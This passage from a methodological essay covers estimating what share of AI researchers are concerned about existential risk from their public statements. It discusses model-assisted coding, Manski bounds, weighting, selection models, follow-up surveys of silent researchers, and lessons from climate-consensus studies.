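These methods correct an estimated share, but they can't identify which texts the model got wrong. In the example, people would probably disagree with the model on about 250 of the 1,800 texts they didn't read, and nobody knows which ones. A person should therefore check any code the model assigns before it appears beside a researcher's name. The methods also treat the human coders' answers as correct, so they don't remove mistakes the coders have in common.

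Comparing two groups requires enough reference codes from each, because the model's error rates may differ between them. If many people in the study have several texts, the team should sample people at random and hand-code all of their texts.

### What models extracted from podcast interviews

Models can also record the reasons people give, which is slow to do by hand. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) used models to analyse almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then extracted 1,943 conclusions from the summaries, along with the premises behind each one. They then labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers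 and made the final decision.

The models classed 106 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. The study then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where they first diverged. Of these points, 40% were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% were current facts and 11% were values. The share for current facts was low given that they made up 39% of the premises.

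Yann LeCun argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually, leaving time to add safeguards, and that good AI systems can be used against dangerous ones. Roman Yampolskiy argued that no one can guarantee permanent control of a system that modifies itself, and that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. A list of their p(doom) figures would show the size of their disagreement but not the reasons for it.

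Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than a test against reference codes. It is easier to accept an answer that the models have already produced than to reach the same answer independently. The students also worked from the summaries, so they couldn't have noticed anything the models lost or distorted when summarising the interviews. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the models had to infer because the guest never stated it. With a guest as famous as LeCun, a model might take such a premise from something he said elsewhere.

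The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are also looser than the codebook's categories. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, said that current AI risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The models classed this statement as optimistic about existential risk. Under the codebook, it would get "no position" for likelihood, because Levine was discussing current risks and didn't say how likely a catastrophe is.

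Koçak and colleagues do not claim to know which arguments are sound or why the guests made them, and they note that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. The split between 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions is not an estimate of what AI researchers think, because the host chose the guests, one guest can account for several conclusions, and some guests, such as the investors Ray Dalio and Marc Andreessen, are not AI researchers.

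*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) covered much more text, with millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. The researchers looked for common ways people frame AI, such as seeing it as a tool or as something like a mind, and did not code each person's position. Studies like these are a good source of arguments and vocabulary for a codebook.

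## Correcting for researchers who say nothing in public

Better coding doesn't help with researchers who have made no public statements. In the invented study of 1,000 researchers, searchers found statements by 200, and coders judged 120 of them to be concerned about AI risk. Anyone who reports that 60% of researchers are concerned is assuming that the 800 silent ones have the same mix of views, which is probably wrong. Reweighting the 200 speakers lowers the figure a little. Asking some of the silent researchers privately lowers it much further and requires weaker assumptions.

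### What the statements show without assumptions

If all 200 codes are right, the share for the whole group lies between 12% (120/1,000), if none of the 800 silent researchers is concerned, and 92% (920/1,000), if all of them are. These limits are often called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski, and they come from splitting the group in two:

share concerned = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × s

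Here 0.20 is the proportion of researchers who speak, 0.60 is the share of speakers who are concerned, and s is the share of silent researchers who are concerned, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The distance between the bounds always equals the proportion who are silent, so a sample ten times as large with the same proportion of speakers would not narrow it.

Opinion polls have the same problem, usually in a worse form. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, looked at a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 voters from the summer of 2024. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4% of the people the pollsters tried to reach had answered. With no assumption about the rest, Dominitz and Manski put the result at 50.1%, plus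 or minus 49.3 points. The same formula gives 52%, plus or minus 40, for the 1,000 researchers. (These margins are the typical error in the worst case, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2.5 points.)

A team can narrow the bounds by making assumptions about the 800 silent researchers, since few people would accept that all of them might be concerned. If the share of silent researchers who are concerned is no higher than the share of speakers, the upper bound falls from 92% to 60%. If it is also at most 30 percentage points lower, the lower bound rises from 12% to 36%. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) developed a method for combining an assumption about the direction of the bias with other restrictions.

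Even a mild assumption can change the conclusion. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that voters who didn't answer were between zero and ten points less favourable to Trump than those who did, the estimate for him fell to 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1, so he no longer had a clear lead.

It is plausible to assume that AI researchers who say nothing in public are less worried about AI risk than those who speak, because people who have thought more about the risk tend to be more worried by it. But the assumption may fail for employees of AI companies, who may keep quiet about their worries because of their jobs. A team could reasonably make the assumption for academics and leave the direction open for company staff.

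### Weighting the speakers

*Post-stratification* reweights groups in a sample to match their known shares of the population. Laboratory staff make up 200 of the 1,000 researchers but 100 of the 200 speakers, so the raw figure of 60% gives them far too much weight:

| Group (all numbers invented) | Researchers | Speakers | Concerned speakers | Share of speakers concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 200 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
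| Academics | 800 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Giving each group its true share of the population produces

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.54

The estimate falls from 60% to 54%. The sampling error grows from 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points because the 100 academics now represent 800 people.

This kind of correction can matter more in real data. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence were the readiest to answer, at 65%, and gave an average of 24%. Members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors answered at rates of 10% and 29%, and gave averages of 6% and 8%. The published average for everyone was 18%.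 If each group counts according to the number of people invited, it falls to about 12%. (That still describes only the people invited, who were an odd mixture to begin with.)

The most useful groups for weighting differ both in how often people speak and in what they think. Employer, seniority, country and whether someone has published on AI safety are obvious choices, and the team can find all of these for silent researchers too. But it can't use every combination, because some would contain too few people who have spoken. If the sample has 30 junior laboratory researchers in China and none of them has spoken, the team has nobody to reweight. If only one has spoken, that person's opinion counts for all 30.

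### What weighting cannot repair

The 54% is right only if speakers and silent researchers within each group hold the same views. Nothing in the 200 statements can test that. All three situations below would produce exactly the same statements and the same weighted estimate:

| Silent laboratory staff concerned | Silent academics concerned | True share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 54% |
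| 35% | 25% | 33% |
| 70% | 75% | 72% |

In the last row, weighting made the estimate worse. The raw figure of 60% was too low, and the correction lowered it further.

Dominitz and Manski call weighting useless for someone who knows nothing about the people who don't answer. Without assumptions about those people, the share who are concerned could be anywhere from 35% to 85% among laboratory staff and from 6% to 94% among academics. Combining those ranges in proportion to the groups' sizes gives 12% to 92% again, so weighting hasn't narrowed the overall range. In practice a team does know something, and correcting an obvious imbalance between groups is better than leaving it. But the team shouldn't present 54% as free of selection bias.

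### Weighting by the chance of speaking

With many traits, it is easier to estimate each person's chance of speaking than to sort people into groups. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this in three steps:

1. Fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts from employer, seniority, country and so on whether a researcher has made a codable statement. The team can fit it to all 1,000 people, because it knows these traits for everyone.
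2. Give each speaker a weight of one divided by their estimated chance of speaking.
3. Calculate the weighted share of speakers who are concerned.

If employer is the only trait, the method reproduces post-stratification. Half the laboratory staff speak, so each speaker gets a weight of 2. An eighth of academics speak, so each who does gets a weight of 8. With these weights, the concerned speakers count for 70 × 2 + 50 × 8 = 540 out of 1,000 researchers.

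The team used similar weights to correct the model's codes when people had checked only some of the texts. It knew each text's chance of selection because it had chosen the texts itself. But researchers decide for themselves whether to write publicly, so the team has to estimate their chances of doing so. Those estimates can leave out the main reason researchers write or stay silent, which may be the opinion itself. The method also fails for people who have no chance of speaking, such as staff whose employer forbids it, because no speaker represents them.

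Very unequal weights make the result unstable. A doctoral student with a 2% chance of speaking who has written one post gets a weight of 50, as much as 25 laboratory researchers combined. A standard formula for the loss of precision divides the number of speakers by one plus the square of the weights' relative spread (their standard deviation divided by their mean). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) also uses this formula. With weights of 2 and 8, the 200 speakers give as much precision as 200/1.36, or about 147, equally weighted ones. Teams often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but puts back some of the bias.

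### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a model for people who select themselves for reasons that the data doesn't record. It has two equations. For a numerical answer such as p(doom), they are:

- a person speaks if a + b·z + u is above zero
- their answer is c + d·x + e

The traits z affect whether a researcher speaks publicly, and the traits x affect the researcher's answer. All other influences on speaking are included in u, and all other influences on the answer are included in e. If u and e tend to be high together, researchers who speak tend to give higher answers than similar researchers who stay silent would.

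Heckman's model assumes that u and e jointly follow a bell curve. The average answer among speakers is then

c + d·x + ρσλ

where ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ depends on how likely the person was to speak. For someone with a 50% chance, like the laboratory staff, λ is about 0.8. For someone with a 12.5% chance, like the academics, it is about 1.6. An academic who speaks despite the low odds probably had a strong hidden reason, so the model makes a larger correction. The analyst works out λ for each speaker from the first equation, adds it to the second as an extra variable, and then removes its effect to estimate what everyone would have answered. A closely related model handles yes-or-no codes.

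Laboratory staff and academics might simply have different opinions, and if employer is the only trait in the data, the model can't separate that difference from the effect of λ. Separating the two requires a variable that affects whether people speak but doesn't itself affect what they think, which economists call an *instrument*.

A random invitation would work. Suppose a magazine had picked half of the 1,000 researchers by lot and asked them to write about AI risk (the numbers are again invented):

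| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 500 |
| Speakers | 150 | 50 |
| Concerned speakers | 85 | 35 |
| Share of speakers concerned | 57% | 70% |

Because the magazine chose at random, the two halves should hold similar views. The invitation brought in about 100 extra speakers, about 50 of whom were concerned. People who needed an invitation were therefore less likely to be concerned than people who spoke anyway, and those who stayed silent even when invited are probably less likely still. A model that assumes a bell curve would extend this pattern and estimate that about a third of all 1,000 are concerned.

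Without the bell-curve assumption, the invited half of the same data gives bounds of 17% to 87%. Most of the model's precision therefore comes from an assumption about how unobserved values are distributed. With so few speakers, the gap between 57% and 70% could also easily be chance.

Real studies of AI researchers rarely have anything as good as a random invitation. These are some candidates:

- *The employer's rules on speaking in public.* People choose employers partly for their views on AI, and colleagues influence one another.
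- *Having a social media account.* It makes speaking easier, but people also pick up opinions there.
- *Invitations to podcasts.* Hosts often choose guests because of what they think.
- *Writing mainly in English.* Language may be related to opinion, since timelines differ with where researchers studied.

Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, note that selection models need either a variable that affects whether an outcome is observed but not the outcome itself, or strong assumptions about the shape of the data, and that these are often hard to defend. A study of AI researchers could reasonably use a selection model as an extra check, but not for its main estimate. A team that can contact a random half of its sample would learn more by asking those researchers what they think than by using a selection model.

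### Asking a random sample of the silent

The strongest remedy is to choose some of the silent researchers at random and work hard to get an answer from each. Coppock and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1938 and credit Hansen and Hurwitz with applying it to surveys in 1946. Hansen and Hurwitz considered a cheap postal survey followed by interviews with a random sample of those who hadn't replied.

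In the invented study, the team sends a short private questionnaire to 100 of the 800 silent researchers. Sixty answer, and 15 of those are concerned, or 25%. If the 60 are typical of all 800, about 200 silent researchers are concerned. Adding the 120 concerned speakers gives

(120 + 0.25 × 800) / 1,000 = 0.32

The estimate falls to 32%, from 60% for the speakers alone and 54% after weighting. Its standard error is about 0.80 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.045, so the 95% interval is about 23% to 41%.

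That interval assumes that the 40 people who ignored the questionnaire resemble the 60 who answered. Bounds that cover every possible answer from the 40 don't need this assumption. If none of the 40 is concerned, 15% of the silent researchers are concerned, and the share for everyone is (120 + 120)/1,000, or 24%. If all 40 are concerned, the figure for the silent researchers is 55%, and the share for everyone is (120 + 440)/1,000, or 56%. The questionnaire narrows the gap between the bounds from 80 points to 32. Allowing for sampling error at both ends, using the method Coppock and colleagues describe, gives a range of about 19% to 63%.

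Coppock and colleagues also suggest checking results between the two extremes. Suppose that some fraction of the 40 differ as much as possible from the 60, and the others resemble them:

| Fraction of the 40 who differ | Lowest share of all 1,000 | Highest share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 32% |
| A quarter | 30% | 38% |
| Half | 28% | 44% |
| Three quarters | 26% | 50% |
| All | 24% | 56% |

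Ignoring sampling error, most researchers could be concerned only if at least 33 of the 40 who didn't answer were, compared with 15 of the 60 who did. That would be surprising, though not impossible if worried people were afraid to reply.

The response rate matters more than the number of questionnaires sent. If the team wrote to all 800 silent researchers and 160 replied, 40 of whom were concerned, the bounds would be 16% to 80%, twice as wide as with 60 answers from 100 people. The team would do better to write to fewer people and use the time saved to persuade them to reply.

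A 60% response rate is optimistic for busy researchers, so the questionnaire should be very short. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group behind the 2023 survey encouraged responses by paying people, announcing the survey in advance, sending many reminders and keeping the topic vague in the invitation. Keeping the topic vague is particularly helpful here, because an invitation that mentions extinction would attract researchers with some views more than others.

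This method has its own assumption, which Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*: a person's answer should be the same whichever way the team obtains it. Public essays and private questionnaires are very different ways of obtaining an answer. Someone may sound more or less worried in print than in private, and a researcher who has never thought about extinction may make up an opinion when a form asks for one. Some precautions help:

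- The questionnaire should use the codebook's definition of catastrophe and include "no view" as an answer.
- The team should send it soon after the date window closes, before some new event changes people's minds.
- It should send the same questionnaire to a random selection of speakers.

The last of these lets the team use private answers for both groups. For example, if only 50% of speakers were concerned in private, the estimate for everyone would be 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 30%.

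The questionnaire also makes up for mistakes in the search. Someone whose statement the searcher missed counts as silent, but is as likely as any other silent researcher to receive the questionnaire.

### How much the public statements are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact formula for the damage that selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in a sample average is always the product of three numbers:

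error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the number of people observed. σ is the standard deviation of the views in the population, which is larger the more evenly people are divided. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being observed and holding the view. (It isn't the ρ in Heckman's model, which concerns hidden reasons.)

The formula needs no assumptions about how people came to be observed, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. The invented study shows why, if 32% is the true share. Score each researcher 1 for speaking and 0 for silence, and 1 for being concerned and 0 otherwise:

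1. 12% of all researchers both speak and are concerned.
2. If speaking and concern were unrelated, this would be 0.20 × 0.32, or 6.4%.
3. The difference, 0.056, is the covariance of the two scores.
4. Dividing it by the proportion who speak gives 0.056/0.20 = 0.28, which is exactly the gap between the speakers' 60% and the true 32%.

Meng's formula follows from writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations. In the example, √((1,000 − 200)/200) is 2 and σ is √(0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 0.466, so the correlation ρ is 0.28/(2 × 0.466) ≈ 0.30.

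A correlation of 0.30 may not sound like much. It means that about 38% of concerned researchers speak, compared with 12% of the others. To see how much harm this does, the team can ask how small a random sample would typically be as far from the truth:

n / (N − n) × 1/ρ² = 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.8

The 200 public statements give an estimate about as accurate as three answers from researchers chosen at random would. Weighting reduces the error from 28 points to 22, which makes the estimate as accurate as one from between four and five random answers. If the correlation had been only 0.05, the statements would have been as accurate as 100 random answers.

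These values depend on the true share, and the 32% is only an estimate of it. If the true share were 24%, which is the questionnaire's lower bound, the 200 statements would be worth between one and two random answers. If it were 56%, they would be worth about 150. No one can calculate ρ from the public statements alone. Meng also assumes that the recorded answers can be trusted, so insincere statements would add further error.

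Larger samples don't help if the correlation stays the same. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In one of Meng's examples, the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of −0.005 between responding and supporting Trump would make 2.3 million survey responses (about 1% of eligible voters) only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

### When 250,000 answers were worth fewer than ten

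Bradley and colleagues tested this on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, where official records showed how many adults had received a first dose. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 in each round. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. In April, the estimate from a week of Facebook responses was only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

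A survey by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses in each round, but its 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none.

Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and people without degrees were under-represented and less likely to have had a vaccine. But the Household Pulse weighted by both, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos data by only age and gender, to roughly copy the Facebook weighting, the estimate was two points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook estimate in the same period. How the surveys recruited people evidently mattered more than how they weighted the responses.

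Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 was wrong by 14.

The two large American surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Public statements could similarly give a false picture of trends among AI researchers. Suppose the share of researchers who are concerned stays at 32%, but a wave of resignations prompts more of the concerned ones to speak. The share of speakers who are concerned will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. To measure a trend, a team would need to repeat the private questionnaire as well as the search.

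Vaccination is also unusually easy to check, because official records exist. There is no register of what AI researchers think, so an error of 28 points could go unnoticed without some kind of follow-up.

### Can researchers speak for their colleagues?

An older survey suggests that well-known researchers might not know what their silent colleagues think, although asking them would be much cheaper. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language models, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

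| Statement, shortened | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Language models trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

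The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected what the field believed. Only 18% of respondents routinely posted on Twitter, while 58% followed it without posting much, so a fairly small group could have shaped other researchers' impression of the field. Respondents also underestimated by more than 15 points how many colleagues thought NLP had been good for the world, which may mean that pessimists were overrepresented in public discussion. Researchers who ran a later survey similarly complained that the range of views in AI research is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025).

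Some of these errors may come from guessing. All four predictions in the table are close to 50%, which people might choose if they had no idea. The further a field is from an even split, the more wrong such a guess will be. Respondents did predict a close division on the two questions about artificial general intelligence, where 58% thought it should be a significant priority for the field and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards it. They may have understood the debate, or their predictions may have been close only because the true figures were near 50%.

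The "actual" figures are uncertain too. They come from 327 of 6,323 eligible authors, about 5%, and 37% of the respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Who answered could therefore explain some of the gap between predicted and actual agreement, but probably not all of it. People in industry, for instance, were less keen on other disciplines than academics were, but 68% of them still agreed, well above the predicted 53%.

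Respondents' confidence did not indicate how accurate their predictions were. Those who said they were completely confident had the largest average error, about 21 points, although the differences between most groups were small. A researcher's claim about what colleagues think is therefore a poor substitute for asking them, however sure the researcher sounds.

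## Checking whether the coded position is what the researcher believes

Two coders can agree that a researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is "remote" and both be wrong, because they may have misread the essay in the same way or the researcher may have written something milder than they believe. A team has to ask researchers what their texts say to check the reading, and learn what they think in private to check whether the researchers believe what they wrote. Climate researchers have checked readings on a large scale. Evidence about what AI researchers think in private is thin and partly contradictory.

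### Asking authors to rate their own papers

In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues estimated what share of climate papers accept that humans are causing global warming. Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on a seven-point scale, from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection. Two people rated each abstract, seeing only its title and text. They disagreed about endorsement 33% of the time. After comparing their reasons anonymously, they still disagreed on 16%, and a third person settled those.

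The researchers then emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers by the same criteria. About 14% replied, and they rated 2,142 papers.

| | Abstracts rated by volunteers | Papers rated by their authors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 11,944 | 2,142 |
| No position | 66.4% | 35.5% |
| Endorse | 32.6% | about 63% |
| Reject | 0.7% | about 2% |
| Endorse, among those with a position | 97.1% | 97.2% |

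The share of papers with no position fell by almost half. Some of that drop could be due to which authors replied, but authors and volunteers also rated the same papers differently. When the volunteers had found no position in an abstract, the author rated the paper as an endorsement 54% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the volunteers misread the abstracts. They saw only the abstract, while the authors rated the whole paper, which has far more room to state a position. Authors also know what they believed when they wrote, so they may find a view in the text that no other reader would. A study of AI researchers can avoid the first problem by showing each author the same passage the coders saw. To address the second, someone new should read the passage whenever the author and the coders disagree.

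Cook and colleagues had expected many abstracts to state no position, because scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts. Coders can allow for this by inferring more. In 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes counted papers on the effects of climate change, or on ways to limit it, as implicit endorsements of the consensus, and concluded that 75% of 928 papers endorsed it. Cook's volunteers found endorsements in only 28% of a closely matching set of abstracts. Authors rated 71 of those papers themselves and classed 69% as endorsements, so Oreskes's looser rule came much closer to the authors' own view.

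The codebook for AI researchers is strict too, and it will probably give "no position" to many people who have one. Someone who has spent five years working on preventing an AI takeover presumably doesn't think the danger is negligible. But they might put it at 2% or 50%, so a looser rule would replace a gap in the data with a guess. It is better to keep the strict rule and ask the researchers how often it misses a view they meant to express.

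In the climate study, the extra positions left the consensus at 97% because nearly everyone in the field agrees. AI researchers are more divided, so for them the result could move a lot. Suppose coders find a position on the risk in 34 of 100 texts, and 20 of the 34 (59%) call it serious. The authors then report a position in 30 more texts, of which only six call the risk serious. The share falls to 26 out of 64, or 41%. (These numbers are invented.)

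Even in the climate study, the match at 97% depended on asking a broad question. A stricter question is whether humans cause most of the warming. According to Skeptical Science, only 75 abstracts quantified the human contribution in a way that answered it, and 65 of those (87%) agreed. Among papers rated by their authors, 228 of 237 (96%) agreed. Fewer texts answer more precise questions, and coders of short texts will have the most trouble with the questions that interest policymakers.

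In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), the economist Richard Tol objected that Cook and his co-authors had not tested whether some raters differed systematically from others. He added that they hadn't explained how they kept the raters independent or stopped them from looking up extra information. Replying to earlier criticism by Tol, Cook and his co-authors pointed out that three studies with different methods had all found a consensus of about 97%. They also quoted Tol as having "very little reason to doubt" the consensus.

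That is a good defence of the 97%, but a weaker one of the 66% with no position, which depends much more on how cautious the raters were. The volunteers all accepted the consensus themselves, which might have led them to find it too often, but the papers' own authors reported even more endorsement than the volunteers did. A team coding AI researchers can answer most of Tol's questions in advance by publishing each coder's original ratings and the coding rules.

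### Sorting climate scientists by what they signed

*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) classified 1,372 researchers, rather than papers, as convinced or unconvinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming. Everyone in the unconvinced group had signed statements expressing doubt, while those in the convinced group had signed statements of support or contributed to the 2007 scientific report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. About 97% of the leading researchers were in the convinced group.

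In reply to critics, Anderegg and colleagues argued that signatures are more objective than a coder's reading, because scientists choose for themselves what to sign. Only three of the 1,372 scientists were in both groups, and two of those had signed a statement they did not support. They took this as evidence that the groups were distinct. But checking for overlap reveals a mistaken signature only if the same person is also in the other group, so someone who signed only one statement, and did so by mistake, would remain in the wrong group.

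Another researcher complained that he had been put in the unconvinced group because of a statement he signed in 1992. The reply was that moving him would only strengthen the result, since he was the only one of the top 50 in that group. This is true, but it doesn't address his complaint. Counting only statements from a set period would have excluded the signature.

Anderegg and colleagues counted contributors to the 2007 report as accepting its basic conclusions, reasoning that anyone who rejected them would probably have stepped down. Of the 619 contributors, 117 had signed a statement of support, one had signed a statement of doubt, and about 500 had signed neither. The results were similar when they counted only signatures. The equivalent for AI would be to count everyone on a company's safety team as worried. That may often be right, but it infers researchers' positions from their jobs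 rather than from their statements.

They also acknowledged that some employers forbid staff to sign public statements, and wrote that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". Learning what those people think requires asking them.

Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues asked 1,868 scientists for their views in a survey, reported in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (2014). Among those with more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers, 90% explicitly agreed that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause of recent warming. The 97% figure came from a less strict question and leaves out everyone without a position, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure insincerity. The respondents who thought human influence was insignificant also reported the most media coverage of their views, so a sample of climate scientists' opinions taken from newspapers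 would have overstated the share of dissenters.

The choice of whom to ask also mattered. The survey team deliberately invited about 200 people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science, according to *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses* (2015), the background report from PBL, the Dutch environmental agency behind the survey. These signatories made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half of them had published on climate change only outside peer-reviewed journals.

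### Signs that researchers sound calmer in public

None of the climate studies compared a named scientist's publications with that scientist's private views, though scientists do sometimes hold back in public. *Narratives of hope and concern?* describes climate researchers who censored themselves in public debate although they were extremely worried. Jacob Coxon said in his resignation thread of September 2026 that senior people at AI companies similarly soften their private fears for the press.

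Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard such conversations. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses the idea that everyone might soon be dead. But he valued Coxon's thread for showing what people at the two companies were thinking, and presumed that the view was common there, though not universal. This is useful support because it comes from a sceptic. However, Coxon named nobody, so it is impossible to compare what these people said in private with what they published.

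Some colleagues supported him. Zeteo reported that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) adopts the term "preference cascade" for what happened, meaning that people hide a view until they see others state it, and then many state it at once. If that is right, a study that covered only writings up to August would have badly underestimated how worried these researchers were.

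The replies to Coxon could also have come from people who had been openly worried for years, while people who disagreed stayed out of it. A team can check this by coding what the same people wrote before 8 September. If their earlier texts were clearly milder, they had either been holding back or changed their minds. If they had already expressed as much alarm, their replies are no evidence that they had been hiding their views.

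*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. It drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

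Two dozen sources are much better than one, but they can't show what share of employees "many" is, and people who want the public to know about a danger are more likely to talk to a reporter. The doubts were also mostly about releasing particular models. Under the codebook, thinking a model is too dangerous to release doesn't count as a statement of how likely extinction is.

The same article suggests that the gap between private and public statements may not be very wide. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back. A coder would reach much the same conclusion from statements like these as from the unnamed sources, at least about urgency.

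### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics suspect that public statements are distorted in the opposite direction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction present their own work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors.

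If this affects what individual researchers write, coders will record more concern than people really feel. But Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the argument, in which a sincere warning can still help to sell the product. He reasons that a warning that AI could end civilisation also implies that it can handle tasks like answering emails, which helps sales whether or not anyone intends it. On this account, a warning's commercial value is not evidence of whether the person who gave it believes it, so a coder has no reason to discount it.

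A statement is better evidence of what a researcher believes when they gave something up to make it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his equity by leaving. People rarely give up that much to promote a view they don't hold, so this is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show whether the colleagues who stayed agree with him.

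Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and has more to gain from its success. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Hubinger publicly put the risk of extinction above 10%, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, an admission that an advertisement would normally leave out.

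If people with shares in AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI to help sell it, they should sound more worried in public than in private. If they play down the danger to seem sensible, they should sound less worried in public. Both could be happening, even in the same company. Only comparing the same people's public and private answers can show how common each is.

### A 2021 survey and the published estimates

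A 2021 survey does not settle whether the coded positions match what researchers believe, because its author published the answers without names. In May that year, a researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

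One commenter had collected about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public ones from individuals at the same organisations. The commenter expected the survey's result to fall near the middle of these, but it was about the fourth highest. The survey's author had suspected that public estimates might run low, because a high probability can make someone sound like a crank while a low but worrying one sounds sober, and because some people may keep quiet for fear of causing a panic.

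Other anonymous surveys didn't produce high figures, though they should have if that explains the gap. Another survey of people working on AI risk, with 75 respondents, had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Its question covered more kinds of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, so if anything its figures should have been higher.

Part of the difference comes from who answered. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey (19%), but one of 43 in the second (2%). On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, MIRI staff averaged 80% and everyone else who named an employer averaged 28%, so the combined average was about 37%. If MIRI staff had made up 2% of the group, it would have been about 29%.

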